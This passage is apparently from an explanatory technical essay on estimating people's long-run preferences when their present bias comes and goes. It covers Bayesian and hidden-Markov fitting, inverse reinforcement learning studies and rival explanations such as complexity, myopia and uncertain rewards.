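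Decision times may also help. In the drift-diffusion model, a standard account of decision times, people accumulate evidence until it favours one option strongly enough, so they take longer when the options are close in value. The options differ by 1.25 units on a biased day and 3.5 on an unbiased day, and with α = 2 the model predicts that biased decisions take about 2.4 times as long. Long decision times would therefore help to identify the occasional choice to wait on a biased day. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) applies the model to 100 people's choices between money now and money later, and finds that adding response times improves the model's predictions. But applying the model to fleeting bias in this way assumes that temptation changes only the values people compare. If temptation also makes people hasty, biased decisions could be faster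 than unbiased ones.

### When the parameters are unknown

So far the observer has known p, β, δ and α. Normally they have to estimate these as well, and a single share of choices can't determine five unknowns. Even if only p and L are unknown, very different pairs of values produce the same 28%.

| p | L | Takes 6 now over L tomorrow | Takes 8 now over L tomorrow | Takes 6 tomorrow over L the day after |
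|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 8 | 28% | 77% | 8% |
| 0.30 | 10 | 28% | 33% | 1% |
| 0.43 | 12 | 28% | 43% | 0.3% |

Raising the immediate reward to 8 separates the three explanations, much as varying the rewards does in the plateau test. Here the observer doesn't know L, so they vary the immediate reward instead. The plateau then runs from βδL to δL, and the observer can work out β and the product δL from its edges. To separate δ from L, they also have to vary the delay. If δ is 0.95 and L is 10, lengthening the delay from one day to five lowers the later reward's long-run value from 9.5 to 7.7, whereas if δ is 1 and L is 9.5, the value stays at 9.5.

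Estimating α requires repeated choices near an edge of the plateau, where errors are common. The observer also has to fix the value of one reward, here the 6, as a unit, because doubling every value and halving α would leave all the choices the same. If β is close to 1, biased and unbiased days look so alike that the choices contain almost no information about p.

Observers using existing records can't set the rewards, so they have to rely on the comparisons between situations described earlier. Abbring and colleagues cite studies that used such comparisons to examine present bias in women's decisions about mammograms and in demand for insecticide-treated bed nets.

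### Fitting the model step by step

The full procedure for one person is as follows.

1. List every choice with its date, the two rewards and their delays.
2. Choose a prior for each unknown, which is a probability distribution over the values that seem plausible before looking at the choices. The priors for p and β should lie between 0 and 1, the prior for a daily δ should be concentrated near 1, and α must be positive.
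3. For any candidate set of values, use the formula for P(now) to calculate the probability of each choice, and multiply these probabilities together. A computer adds their logarithms instead, because the product of hundreds of probabilities is too small to store accurately.
4. Multiply the result by the prior probability of the candidate values, and rescale so that the total over all candidates is 1. This gives the posterior, the probability of each candidate given the choices.

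Suppose the three rows of the last table are the only candidates and the observer starts by giving each a probability of one third. The person then chooses ten times between 8 now and the later reward, and takes the 8 three times. The posterior probabilities are 0.4% for L = 8, 58% for L = 10 and 42% for L = 12, so ten choices are enough to reject the lowest value but can hardly separate the other two. If the person instead takes the 8 in 33 of 100 choices, the probabilities become practically zero, 88% and 12%.

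With five unknowns and 50 possible values of each, there are more than 300 million candidates, so checking them all is impractical. Sampling methods instead repeatedly propose a small change to the current values. They always accept a change that raises the posterior probability, and accept other changes only some of the time. After many thousands of steps, the proportion of steps spent near each set of values approximates its posterior probability. If the choices provide little information about L, the samples will be spread over a wide range and will largely reflect the prior, so the observer should try several priors.

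Expectation-maximisation is a faster method that searches for a single best estimate. It alternates between calculating how likely each choice is to have been biased and re-estimating the parameters from those probabilities. Suppose the observer knows everything except p and starts by guessing 0.5. Bayes' rule then makes each "now" choice 99.9% likely to be biased and each "later" choice 7.1% likely. If 27.8% of the choices are "now", the average probability of bias is 0.329, which becomes the new estimate of p. Repeating the calculation gives 0.303 and then 0.300. When several parameters are unknown, the method can settle on values that are better than nearby ones but not the best overall, so running it from several starting guesses helps.

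Another assumption is the softmax rule, which makes errors depend only on the difference in value between the options. Some pairs may be harder to compare than others with the same difference. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) allows for this by dividing the difference in value by a measure of the distance between the options. An observer could make the same change in both parts of P(now).

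### Differences between days and between people

Coller, Harrison and Rutström (2010), in *Latent Process Heterogeneity in Discounting Behavior*, fitted almost the same kind of mixture to choices about money. Each of 87 students chose repeatedly between a sum such as $500 today and larger sums after a delay. The delay varied by student, from one to 60 days. To convert money into utility, Coller and colleagues used an earlier experiment on risk attitudes with other students from the same university.

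A model that used quasi-hyperbolic discounting for every choice gave an estimated β of 0.987. In a mixture with exponential discounting, the estimate fell to 0.94, and exponential discounting had a weight of 0.59 (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.74). The single model was also fitted to the unbiased choices, so it understated how strong the bias was when it was present.

Coller and colleagues conclude that roughly half of the students discount in each way. But their formula averages over the two kinds of discounting separately for each choice, as occasional bias does, so it doesn't require any student to stick to one kind. If p is instead the share of people who are always biased, the observer has to average over whole sequences of choices:

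- bias that varies from day to day: multiply together p × (probability if biased) + (1 − p) × (probability if unbiased) for every choice;
- bias that varies only between people: p × (product of all the probabilities if biased) + (1 − p) × (product of all the probabilities if unbiased).

The two formulas agree when each person makes a single choice, but differ when a person makes several. Suppose a person faces the 6-or-10 choice on ten days and takes the 6 on three of them. With the parameters used above, this sequence is more than 500,000 times as likely if bias varies from day to day as it is if bias never changes. A person who was always biased would almost never wait seven times, and a person who was never biased would almost never take the 6 three times. The South Carolina students answered on a single day, so their choices can't show which formula is right.

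### Pooling across people

Estimates for individuals can be very inaccurate when each person has made only a few choices. Coller and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which estimating each person separately implied an annual discount rate of about 472%. From their own data, they estimate 28.6% with exponential discounting alone and about 12% in the mixture.

A hierarchical model avoids such extremes by assuming that people's parameters come from a common distribution, which the observer estimates along with the parameters themselves. As *Hierarchical Bayesian modeling of intertemporal choice* explains, each person's estimate then draws on information from everyone else. Suppose p averages 0.3 across a group, and the group provides as much information about a new person as ten days of that person's own data. If the observer could see directly which days were biased, someone with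 no biased days out of five would get an estimate of 3/15, or 0.2, rather than zero. Someone with 50 biased days out of 100 would get 53/110, or 0.48, because their own data outweigh the group's.

Pooling can give misleading estimates if the group contains distinct types. In the calibration by Duflo and colleagues, for example, some farmers are always patient, others are always impatient and the rest vary. A single bell-shaped distribution would pull the estimates for the first two types towards the middle. *Hierarchical Bayesian modeling of intertemporal choice* addresses this by allowing several sub-populations, each with its own distribution. An observer of fleeting bias could then estimate how many people have a p near 0, near 1 or in between.

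### Episodes that last

When bias lasts for several days, choices on neighbouring days contain information about today's state. A hidden Markov model, in which today's unseen state depends only on yesterday's, uses this information.

Suppose the person takes the 6 on Monday and waits on Tuesday. If bias were independent from day to day, the probability that they were biased on Tuesday would be 3%. With the five-day episodes described earlier, it is 23%. If they also take the 6 on Wednesday, the probability that they were biased on Tuesday rises to 74%, because they are more likely to have waited during an episode than to have had one episode end and another begin within two days.

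A month of daily choices allows more than a billion possible sequences of states, but the observer doesn't need to consider them one by one. For each day, they keep two numbers, one for the biased state and one for the unbiased state. Each is the joint probability of being in that state today and of all the choices so far. To get the next day's numbers, they multiply each number by the probabilities of keeping or changing state, add the two products for each new state, and multiply each sum by the probability of the new day's choice in that state. The sum of the last day's two numbers is the likelihood of the whole record. A similar calculation that runs backwards from the last day lets the observer use later choices to estimate earlier states, as with Wednesday's choice in the example.

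Ignoring episodes also makes the estimate of p look too precise. With five-day episodes, 100 daily choices contain about as much information about p as 17 independent ones.

### Inferring beliefs, bias and preferences from a walk to lunch

Outside experiments, people's choices come in sequences, and their mistakes may reflect false beliefs as well as bias. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) developed a method that infers people's preferences, beliefs and biases together. They applied it to people who walk through a simple grid of streets to find somewhere to eat. Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café but turns aside at a donut shop just before she gets there. Beth takes a longer route to the café that avoids the shop.

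Alice's walk makes little sense for an unbiased person. If she wanted the café, she should have kept walking, and if she wanted a donut, she should have gone to an identical donut shop closer to where she started. A model that allows only random errors can explain her walk only as very erratic behavior.

The method of Evans and colleagues starts from a model of how a person plans. Let U(s, a) be the immediate value of action a in situation s. The value of an action that lies d steps in the future is

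EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + average of EU(s′, a′, d + 1),

where s′ is the next situation and a′ the action taken there. The person chooses by softmax, with d = 0 for the present action. The naive and sophisticated versions differ in how the person predicts a′. A naive planner assumes that their future self will judge outcomes by their delay from today, so they expect to follow today's plan. A sophisticated planner resets the delay to zero when predicting each later choice, because the future self will treat that moment as now.

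A simplified version with one donut shop shows what an observer can learn from Alice's choices. Suppose the shop is three steps away, the café is five steps away on the same route, a donut is worth 10 and k = 1. At the start, the donut is worth 10/4 = 2.5 to Alice. She sets off for the café only if its value V satisfies V/6 > 2.5, so V is above 15. At the door of the shop, the café is two steps away, and she stops for a donut only if V/3 is below 10, so V is below 30. If she sets off for the café but stops for a donut, an observer can therefore infer that she likes the café more than the donut, but less than three times as much.

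Suppose Beth's detour takes seven steps. She prefers it to a donut only if V/8 > 2.5, which means V must be above 20. If V were above 30, she could safely walk past the shop and wouldn't need the detour. These limits also depend on k. With k = 0.2, Alice's café would have to be worth between 12.5 and 14, so the observer has to infer k and V together.

Evans and colleagues add beliefs to the model. A false belief could also explain Beth's route, since someone may set out for a noodle shop without knowing that it is closed and end up at the café. They therefore consider combinations of the person's tastes, beliefs, discount rate, error rate and type (unbiased, naive or sophisticated). They give each component a uniform prior over a limited range, divide the continuous ones into a grid of values and calculate the posterior probability of every combination.

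In one example from Evans and colleagues, a person goes to a donut shop on two walks and to the café on a third. On the third walk, the person takes Beth's detour, which would be pointless for someone with nothing to avoid. Under a model without time inconsistency, these choices imply that the person prefers donuts. Their model gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the café, and this probability is higher if the prior gives less weight to high error rates.

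### How human judges explained the same walks

Evans and colleagues then asked people to interpret these walks. In the first experiment, 120 people saw either Alice's walk or Beth's, after seeing two earlier walks that suggested a preference for the café. They rated several explanations from 1 to 3. The highest-rated explanation was that Alice gave in to temptation in her walk and that Beth avoided it in hers.

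In the second experiment, people had no information about earlier walks or what the walker knew. They wrote their own explanations, 31 for a version of Alice's walk and 40 for a version of Beth's. The three most common kinds of explanation were also the three that the model rated highest. False beliefs and a taste for a particular shop were more common explanations than time inconsistency, and the model also rated them higher. Time inconsistency explains the walks only if the values fall within a narrow range.

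In the third experiment, 50 people saw the two walks to a donut shop and the one to the café, and 54% of them thought that the walker preferred the café. Evans and colleagues compare this figure with the model's 0.59. The similarity is weak evidence that people reason like the model, because someone who is 59% sure that the walker prefers the café should answer "the café". If all 50 people had reached the model's conclusion, they would all have given that answer. The result is also compatible with an even split, since Evans and colleagues report a margin of error of 7 percentage points and the usual 95% margin for 50 single answers would be about 14.

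The experiments show that many people look beyond the most frequent choice when they infer what someone wants. They don't test whether those inferences are correct, because the walkers were invented and had no real preferences to compare them with. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the field needs a better standard than human judgement.

Their walkers also have a constant bias. A walker's choices can vary between walks because the route or the temptation differs, but k stays the same. One could extend their method to fleeting bias by setting k to zero with probability 1 − p on each walk and estimating p along with everything else. A direct walk to the café past the donut shop could then mean that the bias was absent that day, rather than that the person liked the café enough to resist. A detour would still suggest that the person expected to be tempted.

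### What a constant bias can hide

Even unlimited observations may not reveal what a biased person wants in the long run. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, use the example of a gym to show how naive and sophisticated people behave. Joining has a value of −1, exercising a step later has a value of −16, and the benefit a step after that has a value of 30. With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1 before joining, so a naive person joins. At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so they go home. A sophisticated person foresees this and doesn't join. To an observer, that person looks like someone who dislikes exercise too much for the benefit to be worth it.

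Skalse and Abate prove a more general result for softmax choosers in tasks that always end after a limited number of steps. In almost any such task, if the person weighs the next step differently from an exponential discounter, at least two sets of values fit the behaviour equally well but imply different best choices for that exponential discounter. The observer therefore can't tell from behaviour alone what the person would do without the bias.

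The 6-or-10 example shows why. Suppose a person is always biased with β = 0.5, and the observer doesn't know whether waiting is pleasant in itself. Waiting might have no immediate value and lead to a reward of 10, which gives a biased value of 0.475 × 10 = 4.75. Or it might be worth 4 immediately and lead to a reward of 1.58, which gives 4 + 0.475 × 1.58 ≈ 4.75. In both cases, the person takes the 6 on 92% of days. But the person's long-run preferences differ. Without the bias, waiting is worth 9.5 in the first case and 5.5 in the second, so taking the 6 is the right choice only in the second case.

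A bias that comes and goes makes this problem easier. If the bias is active on only 30% of days, the person takes the 6 on 28% of days in the first case and 79% in the second. Skalse and Abate's proof covers people with one fixed discount function, but here the observer sees choices made under two. The observer still has to know or estimate how often each applies.

### Estimating discounting from the moment of switching

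If the observer already knows what each outcome is worth, they can focus on the shape of the discount function. Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, infer it from when a person switches from one activity to another. The person switches when the new activity becomes better than the old one, so the two must be equally good at that moment. The inferred function is the one that makes their values as nearly equal as possible at every observed switch.

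Schultheis and colleagues use a general hyperbolic curve,

S(t) = 1/(1 + t/b)^a.

They interpret S(t) as the probability that an opportunity still exists at time t. The person doesn't know how great the risk is and becomes more willing to wait the longer the opportunity survives, as in Ericson and Laibson's case of uncertain rewards.

Suppose such a person can repeatedly choose between 6 units now and 10 a day later. They switch to waiting when the probability of surviving another day reaches 0.6. If a = 2 and b = 2 days, this happens after 1.4 days, but they would switch at the same time if a = 1 and b = 0.06, or if a = 3 and b = 3.95. A second pair of rewards distinguishes these three cases. If the choice is between 8 now and 10 a day later, the person switches after 3.9 days when a = 1, 6.5 days when a = 2 and 9.0 days when a = 3.

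Schultheis and colleagues' method handles much more complicated tasks, in which the value of an activity depends on a series of later actions. They use neural networks to approximate these values and calculate how changes in a and b would affect them. They tested the method on two simulated problems. In one, a person decides whether to spend or invest their income. In the other, a person moves along a line between a small reward nearby and a large one further away. When they added random noise to the switching times, the best-fitting values of a and b were still close to the true ones. They haven't yet tested the method on human choices.

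The simulated people change their behaviour because they have learned something about the risk, so they aren't time-inconsistent in the sense used here. Their patience doesn't fluctuate at random either. Someone with a fleeting bias might switch to spending on a biased day and back to investing the next, and an observer who fits a single smooth curve would misread these switches. To adapt the method, the observer would also have to infer the hidden state at each switch.

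### Foresight that changes with the situation

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to modelling a bias that varies. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people plan over the whole future, whereas its method assumes that they look only a limited number of steps ahead, and that this number depends on the situation. Kim and colleagues applied the method to 52 people who crossed a simulated road on foot and 47 who overtook cars on a simulated highway.

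The method first learns one set of rewards together with several planners that share it. Each planner adds up rewards over a different number of steps, for example 2, 3, 5 or 10 in the crossing task, and uses a learned estimate for everything beyond. The method then estimates how likely a person is to use each planner in each situation. If h is the number of steps, s the situation and a the action, the probability of an action is

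P(a | s) = Σ P(h | s) × P(a | s, h), summed over the possible values of h.

This has the same structure as P(now), with planners of different depths instead of a biased and an unbiased state. But here the weights depend on the situation, whereas p stays the same. An observer of present bias could do the same by letting p rise when, say, the person is tired or a tempting product is in sight. They would have to assume that these circumstances change only the bias, but some circumstances, such as a party or hunger, may also change the value of the reward. Kim and colleagues make a similar assumption when they give all the planners the same rewards.

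They tested the predictions on road layouts and traffic scenarios that weren't in the training data. The table shows how often each model's most probable action matched the one the person took.

| Model | Crossing the road | Overtaking on the highway |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method, planning over the whole future | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One planner with limited foresight | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Several planners, weights fixed within each attempt | 61.7% | 67.5% |
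| Several planners, weights vary with the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Direct imitation, no rewards learned | 68.9% | 79.4% |

On the crossing task, a single planner with limited foresight achieved most of the improvement. Using several planners with fixed weights added less than 1 percentage point, and letting the weights vary within an attempt added 3 more. On the highway, varying the weights made the largest difference, at 4.3 points. Direct imitation did better still, but it learns only what people do, whereas Kim and colleagues' method can separate that from what they want. In the crossing task, for example, the learned rewards favoured moving forward over standing still even in situations where people mostly stood still.

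However, a short planning horizon is different from present bias. Someone who looks two steps ahead may miss a later benefit altogether, whereas a present-biased person knows about it but gives it too little weight. Pointing out the benefit could therefore help the short-sighted planner but not the biased one. The inferred planning depths are also somewhat unstable. When Kim and colleagues retrained their highway model, the estimates of how much a person's foresight changed near another car were only weakly reproducible. They suggest testing whether the depths are real by putting the same person under time pressure. An observer who has estimated p could run a similar test by adding or removing a temptation and checking whether p changes while the long-run preferences stay the same.

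## Checking whether the estimates can be trusted

A fitting procedure returns values for p, β and L for any set of choices, even those of a person with no present bias. Before relying on those values, the observer can fit the model to simulated people whose preferences are known, predict choices left out of the fit, compare the model with rival explanations, and vary p and β to see whether the person's ranking of the options changes.

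### Recovering known values

The observer picks parameter values for an imaginary person, such as p = 0.3, β = 0.5, α = 2 and L = 10, and simulates that person's answers to the same offers, on the same dates, as in the real study. They then fit the model to those answers without using the true values, and repeat the simulation and fitting several hundred times. The estimates should centre on the true values, and a 95% range should contain the true value in about 95% of the simulations.

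Simulations like these show in advance whether a study is big enough. Even if the observer could see directly which of 100 days were biased, most estimates of p would fall between 0.21 and 0.39 with independent days, and between 0.08 and 0.52 with the five-day episodes described earlier. An observer who wrongly assumed independent days would still report a range about as narrow as the first, and it would contain the true p in fewer than 60% of the simulations.

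The observer should also simulate people whom the model doesn't describe. If the procedure finds a fleeting bias in a simulated person with a constant β of 0.7, the same finding about a real person means little.

### Predicting new choices

For the second check, the observer fits the model to some of the real choices and predicts the rest. It is better to hold back a whole range of offers than a random sample. In an earlier example, a constant β of 0.97 with many random errors matched a fleeting bias almost perfectly for later rewards between 8 and 16, so the two models would predict a random sample of those choices equally well. But twenty choices with a later reward worth 4 would typically favour the correct model by about 30 to 1. If bias lasts for days, the observer should also hold back whole weeks, because choices on neighbouring days partly reveal a person's state.

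Counting correct predictions is a poor way to score the models. In the 6-or-10 choice, the person is more likely to wait whether they have a fleeting bias, a mild constant bias or no bias, so every model predicts "wait" and is right about 70% of the time. A better score is the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the person's actual choice.

Even excellent predictions don't show that the inferred values are right. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, for example, Rohin Shah and colleagues simulated people walking on grids of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried a reward or penalty. They inferred the rewards from the walks. To test the results, they predicted moves on new grids with the same rewards but different walls, and calculated how much of the possible reward someone would earn by planning for the inferred rewards. The table gives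 the results for walkers who were naive hyperbolic discounters and made no random errors.

| Method of inference | New moves predicted correctly | Share of possible reward earned |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network that learns how people plan, trained from scratch | 71% | 3% |
| The same network, first trained to plan optimally | 62% | 88% |
| Exact planner that assumes nearly optimal choices | 25% | 96% |

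The best predictor of moves was almost useless for inferring the walkers' preferences. It earned the same 2.6% for every kind of walker, which suggests that the network had learned to predict moves without using the rewards. The exact planner often predicted the wrong move because many squares have several equally good moves, but it still found the valuable squares.

### Comparing rival models

A model with more parameters can fit better by chance, so the observer has to penalise the extra parameters. Under one common rule, the Bayesian information criterion, each extra parameter must make the data at least ten times as likely when there are 100 observed choices. This rule is unreliable for occasional bias because p has no effect when β = 1. A safer method is to simulate data sets from the simpler model and count how often the more complex model fits them better by at least as much as it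 did the real data.

The winning model may still be bad, so the observer should also check patterns that the fit didn't use. If a person lapses on 30 of 100 days and each day is independent, they should lapse on two consecutive days about 9 times. If the lapses come in five-day episodes, the expected number is about 24. A count near 24 would rule out independent days, even if that model predicted the overall frequency of lapses perfectly.

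Strack and Taubinsky's results cover one rival explanation, changing tastes. Three other explanations involve neither changing tastes nor present bias.

### Choices that are hard to work out

People may discount strangely because they find it difficult to work out what a delayed reward is worth. Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2023), in *Complexity and Hyperbolic Discounting*, tested this by removing the delay. Their 500 participants valued delayed payments, such as $50 in 12 months, and immediate payments, such as $50 reduced by 4% 12 times in a row. Enke and colleagues call the second kind of question an atemporal mirror. It has a correct answer, and impatience can't affect participants' answers because nobody has to wait.

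In both tasks, people marked payments down too much for one or two rounds of shrinking and too little for many rounds. With real delays, the annual discount rate implied by their answers fell by 5.6 percentage points for each extra year. In the mirrors it fell by 4.8 points, or 86% as much. Enke and colleagues fitted the β–δ formula to the mirrors and got a β of 0.85, which reflects only mistakes. The average β in the 6-or-10 example is also 0.85.

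A rule of thumb can produce this pattern. Someone who is unsure of the answer might move 30% of the way from the correct value towards half the original amount. After one round of shrinking, $100 is worth $96, but this person would say $82. After 84 rounds it is worth $3, and they would say $17. Their implied discount rate per round falls from 18% to 2%, although the true rate is always 4%.

In a separate experiment, 645 people valued delayed payments and then said how certain they were of their answers. As the delay grew from one month to seven years, the implied annual discount rate halved when they were certain and fell by a factor of 4.5 when they were uncertain. Another 302 people saw either the payments or the dates as sums to work out, such as (4 × 8/2) + (8 × 9/2) − 12 for $40, and had 25 seconds to answer. They became more impatient over short delays and less sensitive to long ones.

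Most of these payments were hypothetical, but uncertain people were also less sensitive to delay in an experiment with real food-delivery vouchers. The 86% describes how the discount rate changes with the length of the delay, so it doesn't mean 86% of all impatience is a mistake. Answers to the two tasks had a correlation of 0.34 across matching questions, which is high for this field but leaves most of the variation unexplained.

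To separate complexity from occasional bias, the observer can offer a choice between 6 units now and 10 units reduced once by 5%, also paid now. A person with occasional bias should choose the 9.5 units every time, whereas someone who struggles with the calculation should make errors here too. The observer can also postpone both rewards. Enke and colleagues found that people were more patient when both payments were postponed, but that adding the same number of shrinking steps to both payments in a mirror had no such effect. They therefore recommend estimating present bias from choices with postponed payments rather than from the shape of the discount curve.

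In Enke and colleagues' study, people changed their answers in 60% of repeated questions within the same session. If present bias lasts for at least an hour or so, it can't explain these changes, though it can explain changes from one week to another.

### Rewards that are hard to imagine

Gabaix and Laibson (2022), in *Myopia and Discounting*, describe people who care about the future as much as the present but can't see it clearly. Such a person imagines a future reward, and the result is right on average but contains random error. Because they know this, they combine it with what rewards of that kind are usually worth. If the usual value is zero and the variance of the error grows in proportion to the delay t, the average estimate of a reward worth u is

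u/(1 + kt),

where k is the variance of the error for one day's delay divided by the variance of the rewards themselves. This is exactly the hyperbolic formula, although the person has no preference for earlier rewards.

Such people also choose inconsistently because the error differs each time. If rewards vary around zero with a standard deviation of 9.5, and the error for a reward one day away has a standard deviation of 4.8, then k is about 0.25 and the person multiplies what they imagine by about 0.8. They take 6 now over 10 tomorrow whenever they imagine the 10 as less than about 7.5, which happens 30% of the time.

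Lapses are as frequent here as in the example of occasional bias, so a good fit won't distinguish the two cases. Gabaix and Laibson prove that a researcher who fits an ordinary discounting model with normally distributed errors will recover the hyperbolic curve and mistake it for a preference. The person's refusal to pay for commitment wouldn't distinguish the cases either, since naive present-biased people also refuse.

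The postponed choice is more useful. When both rewards are delayed by a day, the person has to imagine both, and the later one is especially unclear. With the same numbers and independent errors, they choose the 6 38% of the time, whereas a person with occasional bias never does.

Another test is to offer a later reward that is worse than usual. If rewards of this kind are normally worth 8, the person will on average estimate that a reward of 5 tomorrow is worth about 5.6, so they would tend to wait for it even if they could have 5.3 now. Present bias can't produce this mistake because it never makes a later reward look better than it is.

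Gabaix and Laibson suggest improving the person's view of the future. If more information or experience halves the error in the example, the person takes the 6 only 7% of the time. They cite an experiment by Imas, Kuhn and Mironova in which people who had to think for an hour before dividing up a task chose more patiently. They describe monkeys that discounted rewards by 10% per second in an abstract computer task but showed very little discounting in a similar foraging task. If the bias is instead occasional, a clearer picture of a familiar reward should make little difference. This test needs care, though, because people may also use experience or an extra hour to find ways of resisting temptation, and a delay before choosing could outlast the biased state.

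### Rewards that might not arrive

Someone may also take the smaller reward because they fear losing the larger one. In the 6-or-10 example, an unbiased person would have to see at least a 37% chance of losing the 10 overnight to prefer the 6. Tannira and Bettencourt (*Why wait?*, 2026) treat such risks as the most important source of discounting. But they note that the risk of death alone predicts discount rates 10 to 100 times lower than those observed in people and animals, so the danger would have to come from something else, such as a broken promise or food going bad. They also show that expecting a reward to grow more slowly has the same effect on choices as discounting it more steeply.

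In 1998, the biologist Peter Sozou showed that the constant but unknown risk described earlier can produce exactly the hyperbolic curve. If the person's beliefs about the daily rate of loss follow an exponential distribution with mean k, the chance that the reward survives for t days is 1/(1 + kt). Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin's 2005 explanation depends instead on the possibility that rewards arrive earlier than expected. While both rewards are far off, the large one is attractive partly because it may come early. If it still hasn't arrived when the small one is nearly due, the remaining wait can be too long to be worthwhile.

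An unknown risk can produce the same pattern as present bias when the choice is postponed. With k = 1 and no other discounting, the person takes 6 now over 10 tomorrow but plans to wait for the 10 when both rewards are a day later, as in the earlier example of hyperbolic discounting. If the offer still stands the next day, the person has learned that the risk is probably lower than they feared. The offer now has a 2/3 chance of lasting another day, so the 10 is worth 6.67 and they keep to the plan, whereas a person with occasional bias would break it 30% of the time.

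An observer can also guarantee the reward, for example by locking it in a box that the person can see. This should make a fearful person wait but not affect present bias. If the person's trust varies from day to day, the observer can ask them each time how likely they think the reward is to arrive.

| Explanation | Observation that would support it | What occasional bias predicts |
|---|---|---|
| The choice is hard to work out | The same errors when "10 shrunk once" arrives immediately | The person always takes the shrunken 10 |
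| The later reward is hard to imagine | Fewer lapses with better information, and too much waiting for poor rewards | Little change with information, and no excess waiting |
| An unknown risk of losing the reward | A guarantee ends the lapses, and the person keeps plans while the offer stands | The guarantee has no effect, and the person breaks 30% of plans |

### Does the ranking depend on p and β?

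For the fourth check, the observer fixes p and β at several plausible pairs of values, re-estimates the later reward for each pair and sees whether the person's long-run ranking changes. If the person takes 6 now on 28% of days, the ranking stays the same. The estimate favours waiting even when the observer assumes no present bias, and allowing for bias raises the estimate of the later reward, because bias can only push the person towards the 6.

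A person who takes the 6 on 60% of days is harder to judge. The table gives the estimated present value of their later reward on an unbiased day, with α = 2. If this value is above 6, their long-run preference is to wait.

| Assumed p | β = 0.9 | β = 0.7 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.85 | 5.88 | 5.89 |
| 0.3 | 5.96 | 6.12 | 6.14 |
| 0.5 | 6.08 | 6.54 | 6.68 |

Here, whether the person prefers waiting in the long run depends mainly on p. Someone who was indifferent on unbiased days and always gave in on biased ones would take the 6 on (1 + p)/2 of days. Taking it on 60% of days therefore implies a long-run preference for waiting only if p is above 0.2. With a weak bias, such as β = 0.9, the cut-off rises to about 0.37. An observer who knows only that p is between 0.1 and 0.5 should report that the ranking is uncertain. Observing more choices of the same kind won't resolve the uncertainty,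 but measuring p separately will help, for example by offering a better later reward.

### What unlimited observation leaves open

All four checks are limited to models that the observer has thought of. Skalse and Abate ask what an observer who doesn't know the rewards would still be unable to learn, even with the correct model of discounting and unlimited observations.

A softmax chooser responds only to differences in value between the available options, so adding the same amount to the value of every option in a situation doesn't change the predicted behaviour. Skalse and Abate prove that, for both naive and sophisticated people, changes of this kind are the only ones that leave predicted behaviour unchanged. They call these changes naive and sophisticated potential shaping.

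For an unbiased person, this ambiguity doesn't affect the advice. Suppose the observer thinks that waiting is worth 0 today and leads to 10 units tomorrow, when it is actually worth 8 today and leads to only 1.58 tomorrow. The observer has in effect replaced 8 units today with 8.42 tomorrow. These amounts are equal in value at the person's discount factor of 0.95, so waiting is worth 9.5 in total either way.

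If the person is always biased with β = 0.5, they value each unit tomorrow at 0.475 units today, so 8.42 units tomorrow count for only 4. Without the bias, they would count for about 8, so the exchange is unfair. This is why the two kinds of waiting described earlier, one neutral and one worth 4 in itself, produce the same behaviour but lead to different advice.

The ambiguity can therefore prevent an observer from finding the best policy, meaning the best action in every situation. The observer learns about the rewards through one discount function but has to use them with another. Skalse and Abate prove that even if the two functions weigh the next step equally and differ only at a longer delay, there is some task where the observer can't work out the best policy.

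A recovery check can miss this problem. If both the simulated people and the fitted model treat waiting as neutral, the observer will recover L without noticing that the result depends on that assumption. So it is worth simulating some people who enjoy or dislike the wait itself.

### Values or biases?

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann made a broader argument in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018). Behaviour depends on what a person wants and how they turn wants into actions. If the observer knows neither, any set of wants can explain any behaviour, given a suitable account of how the person acts. As Shah and colleagues summarise the proof, for any set of values one can imagine a person who ignores those values and does whatever the observer saw.

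Someone who chooses 6 now over 10 tomorrow on 30% of days may want to wait but sometimes give in to temptation. They may also want exactly what they choose each day, or always want the 6 and be very bad at getting it. All three explanations fit the record perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, because absurd explanations can be about as simple as the sensible one.

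The usual reply is that we know more about people than their choices. Shah and colleagues use three assumptions to narrow the options:

- A person plans in the same way in similar situations.
- A person is reasonably good at getting what they want.
- The observer already knows what the person wants in some tasks.

Each has a counterpart in the study of present bias. When a person is offered 6 now or 4 now, the observer already knows which they want. If the person nearly always takes the 6, the observer can rule out that they are trying to get the larger amount and failing, provided that they make their other choices in the same way. The model of occasional bias also assumes that long-run values stay the same from day to day and that β is never above 1.

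This is a good reply, but it changes what the observer can claim. These assumptions come from psychology, common sense and what people say about themselves, so a record of choices can't confirm them on its own. Even the first is doubtful, because people may have different biases in different tasks, and Shah and colleagues call it a strong assumption.

### What a wrong model of the bias costs

In 2019, Shah and colleagues measured how much an observer loses by assuming the wrong bias. They simulated optimal planners, naive and sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, walkers who looked only a few steps ahead, and walkers who misjudged the risk of slipping, each with and without random errors. Each experiment used 8,000 demonstrations. One method trained a neural network on 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards to learn how the walkers planned, then used it to infer the rewards in the other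 1,000.

| Share of possible reward earned | Assumes optimal choices | Assumes only random errors | Learns the bias from known rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive discounters, no random errors | 86.4% | 74.4% | 91.1% |
| Naive discounters, random errors | 52.8% | 77.3% | 98.5% |
| Sophisticated discounters, random errors | 51.5% | 74.5% | 98.8% |
| Average over all types of walker | 67.0% | 79.7% | 89.5% |

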